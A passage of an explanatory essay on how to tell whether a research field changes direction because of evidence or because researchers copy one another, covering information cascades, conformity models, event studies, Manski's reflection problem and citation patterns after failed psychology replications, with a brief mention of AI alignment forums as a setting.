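# How to tell whether a research field changes its mind because of evidence or because researchers follow one another

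## What it means for a field to update or to herd

A research field can change direction within a few years. Many of the people who worked on one method switch to another, and conference programmes and job advertisements change with them. Evidence can cause such a shift, and so can imitation, and the two look much alike from outside. Economists and philosophers of science have studied this problem as a case of social learning, the way people form beliefs by watching and listening to one another. The cause affects how much anyone can learn from the shift. If a hundred researchers give up a method, that is strong evidence against it if each of them examined it, but weak evidence if two examined it and the other ninety-eight copied them.

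Suppose twenty people on a beach are wondering whether it will rain, and all of them leave within ten minutes. They could have left for any of four reasons, and their leaving doesn't show which one is right. Each person may have seen a dark cloud and concluded that rain was coming. This is *updating*, which means changing a belief or a direction because of evidence about the question itself. They may instead have packed because their neighbours did, barely glancing at the sky. This is *herding*, which means converging on a choice because others have made it, while giving little weight to one's own evidence. Perhaps an old fisherman left first and the rest trusted his judgement about the weather. This is *deference*, which means adopting someone's judgement because one thinks they are better informed. Or the last bus may have been about to leave, and nobody's opinion about the rain had changed.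 This is a *common shock*, an outside event that moves many people at once without any copying.

Researchers usually have to decide whether a *research agenda*, a line of work with shared methods, aims or people, deserves more of their time. Evidence may come as a *negative result*, a published finding that a method or claim fails a test people expected it to pass. A common shock may be a funder closing a programme. The categories sometimes overlap. For example, a new instrument can draw researchers away from a question just by being available, and then produce results that bear on the question they left.

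### The information cascade

In 1992 two papers showed that rational people can all make the same wrong choice even when they collectively have enough information to choose correctly. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) imagined 100 people choosing in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out knowing that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first.

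The first person goes to A. The second person works out what the first person's tip must have been, and it cancels her own tip for B, so she relies on the common knowledge, which favors A, and goes there too. She would have gone to A with either tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was in. All 100 people eat at A, although the pooled tips would have made it practically certain that B was better. If the second person had followed her own tip, the third person and everyone after would have chosen B. Banerjee called the harm she does to the people behind her a "herd externality", and he gave academics who pick a topic because it is "hot" as an example of people subject to this kind of influence.

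The other paper, *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992), introduced the term "informational cascade", now usually "information cascade". It describes a sequence of choices in which each person rationally copies predecessors regardless of private information, so later choices reveal nothing new. The paper's simplest case needs only fractions and, put in terms of research, runs as follows.

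Researchers decide one after another whether to adopt a new method, which at the start is equally likely to work or not. Each researcher runs a private trial that gives the right answer with probability *p*, here two-thirds. Each sees what the earlier researchers chose but not their trial results, and anyone whose information is evenly balanced tosses a coin. The first three are Ann, Bob and Carol, names taken from a retelling of the story in the survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021).

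Ann has only her trial, so she follows it. Bob can read Ann's result off her choice. If his own trial agrees with hers, he does what she did. If it disagrees, the two results cancel and he tosses the coin. When the method does in fact work, the possibilities are these:

| Ann's trial | Bob's trial | What they choose | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | both adopt | 4/9 |
| right | wrong | both adopt, or they split, by the coin | 1/9 each |
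| wrong | right | both reject, or they split, by the coin | 1/9 each |
| wrong | wrong | both reject | 1/9 |

So the pair both adopt with probability 5/9, both reject with probability 2/9, and split with probability 2/9.

Carol comes next. Suppose Ann and Bob have both adopted the method. The probability of two adoptions is 5/9 if the method works and, by symmetry, 2/9 if it does not, so the odds are 5 to 2 in its favour. If Carol's own trial went badly, the odds halve to 5 to 4, which still favours the method, so she adopts it against her own evidence. She would also have adopted it after a good trial, so the fourth researcher learns nothing from her choice. That researcher therefore faces the same decision as Carol and also adopts, as does everyone later in the queue. By the same reasoning, if Ann and Bob both reject the method, everyone after them rejects it too. If Ann and Bob split,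 their results cancel and Carol is in the same position Ann was.

To get the long-run chance that the crowd settles on the right option, set aside the splits, which only restart the process, and divide 5/9 by the 7/9 of cases in which a pair agrees. The answer is 5/7, about 71%. For any accuracy *p* the formula is

p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)].

The process does not take long. The chance that ten people choose without starting a cascade is (2/9)⁵, roughly one in 1,800.

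The queue's 71% is only slightly better than the 67% that one researcher would achieve alone. If 101 people each ran a trial and voted without seeing anyone else's vote, the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 describes this effect: when independent judges are each right more than half the time, larger majorities are more reliable. Later researchers in the queue would also approach certainty if everyone posted their trial results. At this accuracy, seeing only earlier researchers' choices gives them one seventh of the improvement they would get from seeing the results. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated in their survey that this share stays below one half however good the trials are.

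In the survey, "herd" means only that everyone acts alike from some point on. A herd in this sense forms even when everyone can see all the evidence, but it then forms around the right answer. Agreement in a field therefore doesn't indicate whether researchers copied one another.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch argued in 1992 that the model can apply to scientists even though they publish their trials, because few people, even among physicists, can carefully examine the evidence for every major theory. The rest have to accept other people's decisions, so the three expected a theory's fate to depend on the reputation of its early supporters. Their best example from professional life is tonsillectomy, which surgeons performed more or less routinely on millions of children without controlled studies to support it. In 1938 the rate of the operation was half the national rate in some English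 regions and three times the national rate in others, and the only factor anyone could link to the differences was variation in "medical opinion". Either chance early choices or a wish to do as one's colleagues do would produce such local extremes, so the example illustrates the model but doesn't test it.

A better reason for caution about applying the model is that it requires all-or-nothing choices. When people can adjust by degrees, each adjustment reveals a little of their private information, and according to the 2021 survey, cascades then usually fail to form. For example, a researcher who moves a tenth of her time to a new method reveals more to her colleagues than one who must either join a laboratory or refuse. Research involves both kinds of choice, and nobody knows in what proportions.

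### Why cascades are fragile

Suppose a thousand people have followed Ann and Bob into the new method. The odds in its favour are still 5 to 2, because nobody after Bob added public evidence. Then someone publishes a single trial, no better than Carol's, that goes against the method, and the odds drop to 5 to 4. The next researcher's private trial can now change her decision. If it goes badly, the odds fall to 5 to 8, and she rejects what a thousand people before her accepted. Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that a public result even weaker than one person's private evidence can be enough to make private evidence affect decisions again.

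The mere suspicion that circumstances have changed can also break a cascade. In one of Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's numerical examples, the right choice changes with a probability of only 5%, but the crowd reverses itself with a probability of more than 9%, because its members know that their agreement rests on little information. By contrast, they argue, uniformity gets harder to break as the crowd grows if it comes from punishing dissenters or from a liking for conformity.

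When many researchers suddenly abandon an agenda after one modest negative result, they are updating, because they are responding to evidence. But one modest result would not have moved so many of them if each had held substantial evidence of their own, so their sudden departure suggests that their earlier agreement rested on little independent evidence.

Cascades have proved less fragile in the laboratory than theory predicts. Koessler, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2008), in *Fragility of Information Cascades*, had 96 students at the University of Strasbourg guess which of two urns a computer was drawing from. Some students guessed in sequence after seeing one ball, a clue that was right two times in three. Others watched those guesses and saw a better clue, right four times in five. Given these odds, a better-informed student should always have followed the better clue, even when all the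 earlier guesses went against it. Students should have broken a cascade on 107 occasions, but they did so on slightly under 35% of them.

In a second experiment, the team also paid students for stating their beliefs accurately. The students' confidence kept rising as the run of identical guesses grew, long after further guesses should, in theory, have carried no information. They were treating imitated guesses as independent evidence. This was partly reasonable, since people make mistakes and do not always follow the crowd when they should, so later guesses still carry some information. The team explained much of the behaviour with a model that allowed for such errors. In a research field, a consensus formed by imitation may therefore survive a negative result that should have broken it up, so its survival does not rule out a cascade.

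### When following is reasonable

Each person in the cascade makes the best guess available, and in the worked example the herd is right five times in seven, more often than any member would be alone. Copying people who know more is often a researcher's most sensible choice, particularly on questions outside their speciality.

Deference can still make the group less accurate. If Ann's trials are very slightly more accurate than everyone else's, Bob follows her whatever his own trial shows, and so do all the others. The group is then right only as often as Ann is, slightly over 67% of the time, whereas a group of equals would be right 71% of the time. But if Ann is right 95% of the time, everyone gains by copying her. Bikhchandani and colleagues call people in Ann's position "fashion leaders" and cite an old remedy from the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel. Its judges voted from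 most junior to most senior, so that the juniors committed themselves before hearing their elders. This keeps the votes independent without reducing respect for the elders. Without such a safeguard, a hundred opinions copied from one person provide no more evidence than that person's opinion alone, however good their judgement is.

### Three sources of herding

In a cascade, people copy others because others' choices carry information. People can also herd out of concern for their reputations. In a model that David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein published in 1990, people gain by convincing an employer that they are right, so managers imitate one another to look able. Banerjee contrasted this with his own model, in which people gain only by being right.

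In science the corresponding reward is credit, which can either spread researchers out or crowd them together. Under the *priority rule*, credit goes to whoever makes a discovery first. The philosopher Michael Strevens has argued that this rule normally spreads researchers across programmes in a way that is close to best for society, because newcomers to a crowded programme have a smaller chance of being first. His paper *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013) examines how the rule can fail to do this and leave one programme with far more researchers than is optimal. Herding in this sense doesn't require copying, since a programme could become overcrowded because many people independently misjudged it. To call a programme overcrowded, an observer must also already have a view of how many researchers it should have.

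Some people also just prefer to do what those around them do. Weatherall and O'Connor (2023), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, recall Charles Maitland, a British physician of the early eighteenth century who knew that variolation, a forerunner of vaccination, protected against smallpox, and who still hesitated to perform it in front of his colleagues. (They concede that nobody can be sure conformity was the reason.) To study the effect they simulated networks of scientists who repeatedly choose between two treatments, one of which succeeds 50% of the time and the other slightly more often. The scientists see their neighbours' data as well as their own and revise their beliefs correctly. But the value a scientist puts on treatment A is

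k(a − b) + (expected success rate of A),

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of neighbours who used A and B in the last round and *k* is the strength of the taste for conformity.

In simulations with ten scientists and a better treatment that succeeded 55% of the time, the whole group ended up using that treatment in 96% of runs when the scientists had almost no preference for conforming (*k* = 0.0005). At *k* = 0.1 the figure fell to 55%, barely better than chance, because in the formula one more agreeing neighbour then counts for twice as much as the real difference between the treatments. Groups did worse with more options. With five treatments and *k* = 0.5, they found the best one 19% of the time, compared with more than 88% without conformity. Conformity did less harm when the gap between the treatments was wider, because scientists then had more to lose by going along with the others.

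These simulated scientists shared all their data with their neighbours. Sharing results would help Ann, Bob and Carol, who herd only because they cannot see each other's trials, but it does not remove a desire to conform. The two sources of herding need different remedies, though Weatherall and O'Connor point out that they can produce very similar behaviour. Their simulations also show that scientists can act alike without agreeing. At *k* = 0.1, everyone took the same action in 99% of runs, but everyone also believed it was the better one in only about 16% of runs.

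### Telling the sources apart in the laboratory

Distinguishing a cascade from other herding requires knowing what a person would have done if their private evidence had been different. Çelen and Kariv (2004) found a way to elicit this in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*. Çelen, Kariv and Schotter (2010) later used the same procedure and described it in *An Experimental Test of Advice and Social Learning*. Each subject is assigned a private number between −10 and 10, where high numbers point to option A and low ones to option B. After learning what happened earlier in the queue, but before seeing the number, the subject names a cutoff. The computer records A if the number is above the cutoff and B if it is below.

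A subject's cutoff shows whether her own number could have changed her choice. A subject who sets it at −10 will choose A whatever number she gets, and is in a cascade. A subject who sets it at −8 will probably join the crowd, choosing A nine times in ten if all numbers are equally likely. But a number below −8 would keep her out of it, so the next person can still learn something from her choice. An observer who saw only a row of As could not tell the two subjects apart.

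The 2010 experiment added advice from each subject's predecessor. Subjects were more willing to follow this advice than to copy the predecessor's action, although the design made the two equally informative. Researchers often advise one another, so a record of who changed position and when would miss part of the influence among them.

Nobody has data like these for a research field. The experimenters knew the right answer, fixed the quality of each person's evidence and controlled the order of choice. In a field, the right answer may be unknown for decades, colleagues read the same papers, so their evidence isn't independent, and it is often unclear who decided first. Most importantly, nobody asked the researchers beforehand which result would change their minds. Asking them afterwards is a weak substitute, because someone who followed a friend into a new topic can easily remember having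 followed the evidence. Statistical tests for copying have to rely on behaviour, but the different explanations predict the same behaviour.

### AI alignment and its forums

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people intend, including systems whose work people can no longer easily check. Its researchers work at AI companies, universities and non-profit institutes, and they disagree about which research agendas are worth pursuing. Much of their work appears on two linked websites, often before or instead of journal publication. LessWrong, which opened in 2009, is a general discussion forum with an emphasis on reasoning and AI. The Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018, restricts who may post, and its posts also appear on LessWrong. Both sites carry experimental results and proofs alongside informal arguments for joining or leaving an agenda.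 Readers comment on posts, vote them up or down and sort them by topic tags. A researcher deciding what to work on can therefore find a colleague's evidence, the agenda that colleague chose and other readers' opinions of both on a single page.

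## Four signatures and what each explanation predicts

A researcher who learns of a colleague's evidence and the colleague's choice at the same time may respond to either one, and an observer who sees her change direction can't tell which. The observer can still look for *signatures*, patterns that are more likely under one explanation of a shift than under another. Four are usable in most fields: whether people leave a line of research after negative results are published, what reasons they give, whether groups move separately or follow a leader, and how the numbers of papers, citations and jobs change.

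In a hypothetical example, 40 laboratories use the same blood test to detect early kidney disease. One of them publishes a trial in which the test misses half the cases, and two years later 25 of the laboratories have stopped using the test.

The laboratories may have updated independently, each rechecking the test on its own stored samples and finding that it failed there too. Or they may have deferred to a leader, with Ann, who runs the best-known laboratory, rechecking the test and the rest stopping because they trust her. It could also have been a cascade on thin evidence, in which two small laboratories stopped after a glance at the trial, a third assumed they knew something, and each later laboratory gave more weight to who had already stopped than to its own samples. Finally, the cause may have been a common shock. If the main funder of kidney research closed its programme that spring,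 the laboratories would have dropped the test whatever the trial had found.

| | Independent updating | Leader updates, others defer | Cascade on thin evidence | Common shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | Departures follow the negative result, spread out as groups check it | The leader leaves after the result, and the others leave after the leader | Departures bunch after a few early ones, with little new evidence between them | Departures start at the date of the outside event, with or without a negative result |
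| **Reasons** | Specific observations, differing between groups | The leader names an observation, and followers name the leader or repeat the leader's reason | Other people's choices, or the direction of the field | Money, jobs, tools or access |
| **Independence** | Exposure to the evidence predicts who leaves | Ties to the leader predict who leaves | The number of earlier departures a group has seen predicts whether it leaves | Exposure to the outside event predicts who leaves |
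| **Aggregate counts** | A fall after the result, at the speed of checking | A fall after the leader's move | A fast fall that may later reverse | A fall in several lines of work at once |

Deference and cascades are especially hard to tell apart because most people follow others in both cases. But laboratories that defer to Ann would ignore an unknown group's departure, while laboratories in a cascade would count it.

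### Timing: an event study

The obvious check is to count papers on the blood test before and after the trial. A fall would mean little on its own, because all kidney research may have been shrinking. An *event study* therefore compares the affected line of work with controls, similar lines that had no negative result. A good control here might be a urine test for the same disease that had attracted about as many papers and citations in the years before. The regression is

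yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + Σₖ τₖDᵢₜₖ + εᵢₜ.

yᵢₜ is the number of papers on line of work *i* in year *t*, αᵢ is that line's usual level, λₜ is the effect common to all lines in that year, and εᵢₜ is the unexplained remainder. Dᵢₜₖ equals 1 if line *i* had a negative result and year *t* falls *k* years after it, and 0 otherwise, so it is always 0 for controls. *k* is negative for years before the result. The sum leaves out the baseline, *k* = −1, which is the year just before the result.

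Each τₖ is then a difference between two differences. Suppose the blood test had 100 papers in the baseline year and 70 two years after the trial, while the urine test had 90 and then 85. The blood test's count fell by 30 and the urine test's by 5, so τ₂ is −25.

The urine test is a bad control if researchers who abandon the blood test switch to it. If ten papers' worth of work moved from the blood test to the urine test, the estimated loss would be twenty. The λₜ term also removes only shocks that affect both lines equally. If the funder had cut money for blood tests alone in the month of the trial, the resulting damage would be included in the trial's estimated effect.

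It helps to estimate the effect for each year separately, because a single average can combine a rise with a later fall. Abadie, Angrist and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with American divorce law in *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence*. Between 1969 and 1985, many states began to let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. A single estimate for all the years after the reform is −0.22 divorces per 1,000 people, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the yearly estimates show about 0.3 extra divorces per 1,000 for seven years, then about 0.4 fewer than there would otherwise have been, perhaps because couples who had been waiting to separate did so early. A negative trial result could affect the number of papers in a similar way. Laboratories might publish more about the blood test for two years, while they check the trial, and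 then stop.

Pooling negative results from different years can also mislead, because a simple regression uses lines that have already had their negative result as controls for lines that get theirs later. In a two-state example from Abadie and colleagues, the true effect is 1 in the first year and 4 in the next, but the simple regression gives −0.5. It treats the first state's continuing rise as the background trend and subtracts it from the second state's effect. Estimating each year's effect separately solves the problem in this example, and using controls that never had a negative result makes it less likely.

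### What happened before the event

The event study assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without the negative result, the affected and control lines would have changed by the same amount. This can't be observed directly, but the years before the result allow a partial check. The estimates τ₋₂, τ₋₃ and so on should be close to zero, since the result did not yet exist. Miller (2023), in *An Introductory Guide to Event Study Models*, calls these estimates a type of placebo test.

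If papers on the blood test had already been falling behind for three years, the trial's publication did not start the decline. The decline may even have led to the publication, since people are more willing to publish against a method that is losing supporters. Or researchers may have learned the result earlier, from talks or drafts. The event date should therefore be the day the result first reached them, which can be a year before a journal prints it.

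An analyst also has to choose between counts and percentages. If papers on the blood test rose from 100 to 120 before the trial while papers on the urine test rose from 10 to 12, the trends were parallel in percentages but not in counts. Abadie and colleagues warn that the assumption of parallel trends cannot generally hold for both.

Parallel lines before the event are less reassuring than they look. In *Pre-test with Caution*, Roth took 12 published economics papers and calculated what would happen if the groups in each had been drifting apart steadily all along, at a rate the usual check would catch only half the time. In the worst case, the drift produced an error larger than the effect the paper had reported, and intervals meant to contain the true effect 95% of the time contained it 24% of the time. The error was often larger when the groups passed the check, because chance that hides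 a drift in the early years also tends to exaggerate the estimates for later years. Abadie and colleagues still recommend the check, because they judge that catching some bad comparisons outweighs the risk.

The shape of the change also helps. According to *Interpreting Event-Studies from Recent Difference-in-Differences Methods* (2024), analysts generally find a jump or a kink (a change in slope) near the event date more convincing than a smooth change, which gradual drift could explain. In research, a kink is more realistic to expect than a jump, because people finish the projects they have begun.

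Many agendas have just one dated negative result, which is too few for ordinary standard errors. *Using Pre-Trends for Inference in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) proposes a test that may suit them. It takes the change in the difference between two groups after the event and ranks it by size among the changes in earlier periods. If the new change is larger than all 19 earlier ones, it ranks first out of 20, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time if the periods were otherwise alike. A five-year-old agenda would have that many earlier changes only if someone counted its papers by quarter.

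Even a perfect event study would miss some updating. *Research Waves* (Baccara, Levy and Razin, 2024) models researchers who choose between two fields while news about each arrives at random. In some fields the only news is a breakthrough, so every month without one is mild evidence against the field, and belief in it declines even though nobody has published a negative result. If *p* is the probability that the field is viable and λ is the rate at which a viable field produces breakthroughs, *p* falls at the rate λp(1 − p).

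Suppose researchers start out 60% confident that a field is viable, and expect a viable field to produce a breakthrough every two years on average. After four years without one, they should be about 17% confident. Baccara and colleagues cite the use of mRNA to make vaccines, an idea from the late 1980s for which hopes were fading until the Covid-19 pandemic. Anyone who left after a decade without success was responding to evidence, but an event study would have had no specific event to examine. Researchers in the model choose when to join a field and can never leave, so applying it to departures means extending the model, though the calculation of beliefs stays the same.

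A clear fall after a negative result would appear whether 25 laboratories rechecked the test or only Ann rechecked it and 24 others followed her.

### Reasons: a coding scheme

People who change direction sometimes explain why in an article, a talk or a forum post. A simple way to score such statements is to ask whether each one names an observation, whether that observation came before the move, and whether the writer says what would reverse the decision. Here is how the scheme would treat four invented statements about the blood test:

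| Statement | Names an observation? | Did it come before the move? | Gives a reversing condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In June the test missed 9 of our 20 known cases, so we stopped in July. We'd go back if a larger trial caught 90%." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "We stopped in July, and the trial published in October shows we were right." | Yes | No | No |
| "The field has moved on to urine tests." | No | – | No |
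| "Our grant ended." | No | – | No |

An observation should be specific enough for a stranger to look it up or repeat it. "The results were disappointing" would not qualify. To answer the question about dates, a coder needs evidence of the move from outside the statement, such as a grant application or the start of the last project that used the method. Many people announce a change months after making it, and a result published in between can look like the cause. The reversing condition is included because someone moved by evidence should be able to say what contrary evidence would look like, while someone who moved because others did may never have considered it. Two people should code each statement separately, ideally without knowing whether the writer was a leader or a follower, and report how often they agree.

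A laboratory can score low without having followed others. The one whose grant ended gave an honest reason that points to a common shock, so coders should record outside causes separately. A laboratory that dropped the test because Ann did can still score high by citing the trial, giving its date correctly and borrowing her reversing condition, so it helps to note whose observation each statement names. Twenty laboratories naming failures in their own samples suggests twenty checks, but if all twenty name the same trial, Ann may be the only one who read it closely.

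A bigger difficulty is that most people who stop working on something never explain why, and those with a good reason are probably more willing to write about it. The statements that exist may therefore make a field look more responsive to evidence than it was. They are still worth collecting. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, lists three sources of evidence on whether people influence one another: experiments, people's own accounts of why they act, and records of what they do. He concludes that the records are too weak to support strong conclusions without the other two.

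### Independence: a model of who leaves

If laboratories differ in how much of the evidence they saw and in how close they are to Ann, a regression can ask which difference better predicts who leaves. Let pᵢₜ be the probability that laboratory *i*, still using the blood test at the start of year *t*, drops it during that year. A suitable model is

log[pᵢₜ / (1 − pᵢₜ)] = aₜ + bEᵢₜ + cLᵢₜ + dXᵢₜ.

Eᵢₜ measures exposure to the evidence, for example whether the laboratory treats the kind of patient in whom the test failed. Lᵢₜ equals 1 if the leader has already left and the laboratory has ties to her, such as joint papers or a former student. Xᵢₜ stands for other influences, such as a grant about to run out, and aₜ accounts for anything that changed every laboratory's chance of leaving in that year.

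In the model, a tie to a departed leader multiplies a laboratory's odds of leaving by eᶜ. If a laboratory without such a tie has a 10% chance of leaving, its odds are 1 to 9. If eᶜ is 3, an otherwise identical laboratory with such a tie has odds of 3 to 9, a 25% chance. Independent updating implies a large *b* and a *c* near zero, and deference implies the reverse. To look for a cascade, one would add a term for the number of earlier departures the laboratory knew about.

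Ann's associates use her equipment, treat similar patients and read the same papers, so a result that persuades her is likely to persuade them whether or not they notice what she does. Unless *E* captures all of that shared exposure, the model attributes the rest to *L*, and researchers responding to the same evidence appear to be copying one another.

Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, use the term "spurious herding" for similar decisions that people make independently in response to the same information. When interest rates rise suddenly, for example, many investors sell shares, and each would have sold without knowing what the others did. In intentional herding, an investor would have chosen differently if she had not seen other people's choices. Bikhchandani and Sharma recommend removing the effect of public information, then looking for any similarity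 that remains. They warn that it may still be impossible to separate the two kinds because so many things can affect a decision.

### The reflection problem

Manski called the general difficulty the *reflection problem*. In a lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (Manski, 2006), he compared it to watching a person and their mirror image move almost simultaneously. The image might cause the person's movements, the person might cause the image's, or both might be responding to something else. Someone who knew nothing about optics or people couldn't tell which explanation was right, however long they watched.

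A small calculation shows why more data need not help. Suppose the laboratories fall into clusters of close colleagues, and a laboratory's chance of leaving is

β × (share of its cluster that leaves) + γ × (its own exposure to the evidence),

where β is the strength of copying. In one cluster every laboratory saw the trial, so exposure is 1 for all of them. If nobody copies and γ is 0.4, then 40% leave. Now let β be 0.5 and γ only 0.2. The share that leaves must equal half of itself plus 0.2, so it is again 40%. The evidence had half the direct effect in the second case and copying made up the difference, but the records of who left would be identical.

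The two cases can be told apart when exposure varies within clusters. Suppose that only half the laboratories in a cluster saw the trial. Without copying, 40% of those that saw it leave and none of the others do. With copying, the figures are 30% and 10%. In a cluster where 90% saw the trial, copying would raise the share leaving among those that didn't see it to 18%. An observer could therefore check whether laboratories that never saw the evidence leave more often when more of the other laboratories in their cluster saw it.

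This comparison works only if the observer knows which laboratories look to which. Manski proved that records of behaviour cannot reveal these groups, and that an observer who doesn't already know them cannot establish whether any influence exists. Exposure and group membership must also be related, but only moderately. If everyone in a group has the same exposure, we are back to the case in which 40% leave either way. Every group has the same average exposure if exposure is unrelated to group membership, leaving nothing to compare.

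Even then, laboratories that never saw the trial might drop the test because their colleagues did, or because those colleagues told them about the trial. Manski distinguishes influence through what group members do from influence through the characteristics they bring to the group, and shows that in the standard model the two can fit the same data equally well. This is the important distinction for research, because a laboratory is updating if it drops the test after hearing about the trial, but not if it is only following its colleagues.

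Even if other laboratories left after Ann did, they may not have been following her. Manski cautions that timing can settle the matter only if the analyst already knows how long influence takes to spread, and studies seldom have evidence about that. Ann may also read faster. If she needs a week to absorb a trial and others need six months, she will leave before them even if they have never heard of her.

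A leader's departure provides a cleaner test when it is unrelated to the evidence. If Ann falls ill or becomes a dean, her leaving tells nobody anything new about the blood test. If her associates then drop the blood test more often than similar laboratories with no ties to her, a shared reading of the trial cannot explain the difference. They may still have dropped it because they lost her money or samples, which would be a small common shock confined to her circle.

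### Aggregate counts

Yearly totals of papers, citations or job advertisements are much easier to collect than data on researchers' reasons or their ties to one another, but they are the weakest evidence about causes. Studies of investors had the same problem for years. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (2015) points out that researchers looked for clusters of similar trades and called them herding, although investors reacting separately to the same public announcements would produce the same clusters.

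The shape of the curve is not much better as a guide, because slow growth followed by a rush can occur without imitation. In the model by Baccara and colleagues, researchers choose between two fields and care only about how promising each looks, which they judge from the news it has produced. If the possible news is bad, its absence makes the more promising field look even better. More researchers join, and the more of them there are working in the field, the more reassuring it is to hear no bad news. If researchers are patient enough, entry starts slowly and then accelerates. Unless bad news arrives early enough, everyone ends up in the same field.

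Groups that move in opposite directions can mislead an observer in the same way. Bikhchandani and Sharma imagine domestic investors who can buy only at home and foreign investors who can also buy abroad. When prospects abroad worsen, the foreign investors buy shares from the domestic ones. This looks like one herd buying and another selling, although nobody has copied anybody. University and company researchers also have different options. If a new machine is available only to companies, the two groups may move toward different research even though neither has changed its beliefs.

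Counts can show whether there was a shift to explain. Papers on the blood test might rise from 100 to 120 while all kidney research doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, so that the test's share drops from 10% to 6%. Counts can also reveal a common shock, since a closed funding programme should reduce several lines of work at once, while a failed trial should reduce mainly one. Counting newcomers and leavers separately helps because an agenda can shrink without anyone leaving if students stop joining it. Dates also need care, since a paper published this year usually reflects a choice made a year or more ago, while a job advertisement reflects plans for the next few years.

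### Reversal after minor news

Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that minor contrary news can undo a cascade, so what happens after a shift can also help show whether it was one. If the 25 laboratories dropped the blood test in a cascade, one small favourable study might bring many of them back.

Independent updating should be much harder to reverse. Suppose 30 laboratories each ran a check that gives the right answer two times in three, and everyone can see that 20 checks went against the test and 10 went for it. The surplus of 10 puts the odds against the test at 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. One more favourable check lowers the odds only to 512 to 1, so nobody has a reason to return to the test.

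To use this sign fairly, someone has to judge how minor the news was before seeing the reaction. Otherwise, people can call the cause of any reversal trivial or weighty as they prefer. Outside specialists could rate the study without knowing what followed. Even then, a reversal would not prove a cascade. When the evidence is nearly balanced, minor news can change the conclusions of people who weigh it carefully, and a field that defers to Ann will reverse its view whenever she does. The absence of a reversal is even weaker evidence that there was no cascade, since the students in the experiment by Koessler and colleagues broke cascades far less often than they should have.

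### Combining the signatures

None of these tests is decisive. How much each result should change an observer's mind depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable that result is under one hypothesis than under its rival. The figures that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose an observer thinks updating and herding are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. A signature appears in 80% of shifts caused by updating and in 40% of shifts caused by herding, so its likelihood ratio is 80/40, or 2. If the observer finds the signature, the odds become 2 to 1 and the probability of updating rises from 50% to 67%. A second signature with the same frequencies, independent of the first, doubles the odds again to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

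"Independent" here means that, among shifts with the same cause, finding one signature makes the other no more or less likely. If the second signature always appears whenever the first does, it adds nothing, and the probability stays at 67%. Partial dependence falls in between:

| What the observer finds | Likelihood ratio of the latest finding | Odds of updating to herding | Probability of updating |
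|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One signature | 2 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| A second, independent of the first | 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| A second, partly dependent (given the first, it appears in 90% of updating shifts and 75% of herding shifts) | 1.2 | 2.4 to 1 | 71% |
| A second, fully dependent on the first | 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |

The timing of departures and the reasons given for them are probably dependent, because both rely on the same published result. A laboratory that leaves the field after the trial because Ann left will probably cite the trial too. If an observer already knows that laboratories left after the trial was published, learning that they cite it adds little evidence. Learning that laboratories with no ties to Ann left at the same rate as her associates would add more.

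The absence of a signature is also evidence. The same signature is absent from 20% of updating shifts and 60% of herding shifts, so failing to find it divides the odds of updating by three and lowers the probability from 50% to 25%. This holds only if the observer had a fair chance of finding it. In a field where few people explain why they changed their minds, a lack of stated reasons is nearly as likely under updating as under herding.

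The probability assigned to updating also depends on which other explanations the observer considers. Suppose the observer starts with all four explanations at 25%, and the signature appears in 80% of shifts caused by updating, 40% of those caused by deference, 40% of cascades and 60% of common shocks. Finding the signature raises the probability of updating to only 36%, and finding a second, independent signature with the same frequencies raises it to 48%. An observer who had ruled out common shocks, grouped deference with cascades and started with updating at 50% would have reached 80% from the same two findings.

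## Psychology after failed replications: do researchers leave when a result fails?

Psychology is a good place to test the timing signature, because many of its negative results are strong and have exact dates. In the early 2010s psychologists began to *replicate* well-known experiments in large numbers, running them again on new participants, and often did not get the original result. The Reproducibility Project: Psychology published 100 replications together in 2015, and fewer than four in ten gave a statistically significant result. If researchers respond to such failures, they should cite the original papers less than they otherwise would have.

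### Four strong contradictions

Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021), in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, chose four cases in which the new evidence heavily outweighed the old. In each case, 17 to 36 laboratories repeated the original experiment under a plan registered in advance, with 23 to 211 times as many participants.

The two best-known cases are *ego depletion*, the idea that exerting self-control uses up a limited supply of it, and *facial feedback*, the idea that making a facial expression produces some of the emotion it expresses. Psychologists often measure an effect by *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. In 1998, Roy Baumeister and colleagues reported a *d* of 2.05 for ego depletion, from 67 participants. When 23 laboratories tried to replicate the effect with 2,141 participants,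 they found a *d* of 0.04. In the other two cases, reminders of money and of the American flag were supposed to shift people's attitudes. Those effects shrank from 0.8 and 0.5 to 0.01 in replications.

The team then read 604 articles that cited the original papers, some from the year before each replication and the rest from the years after it, up to 2019. They skipped the year of the replication because articles already in press could not have reflected its result. One reader classified each citation as favourable, unfavourable, equivocal or neutral, and a second reader checked the classification.

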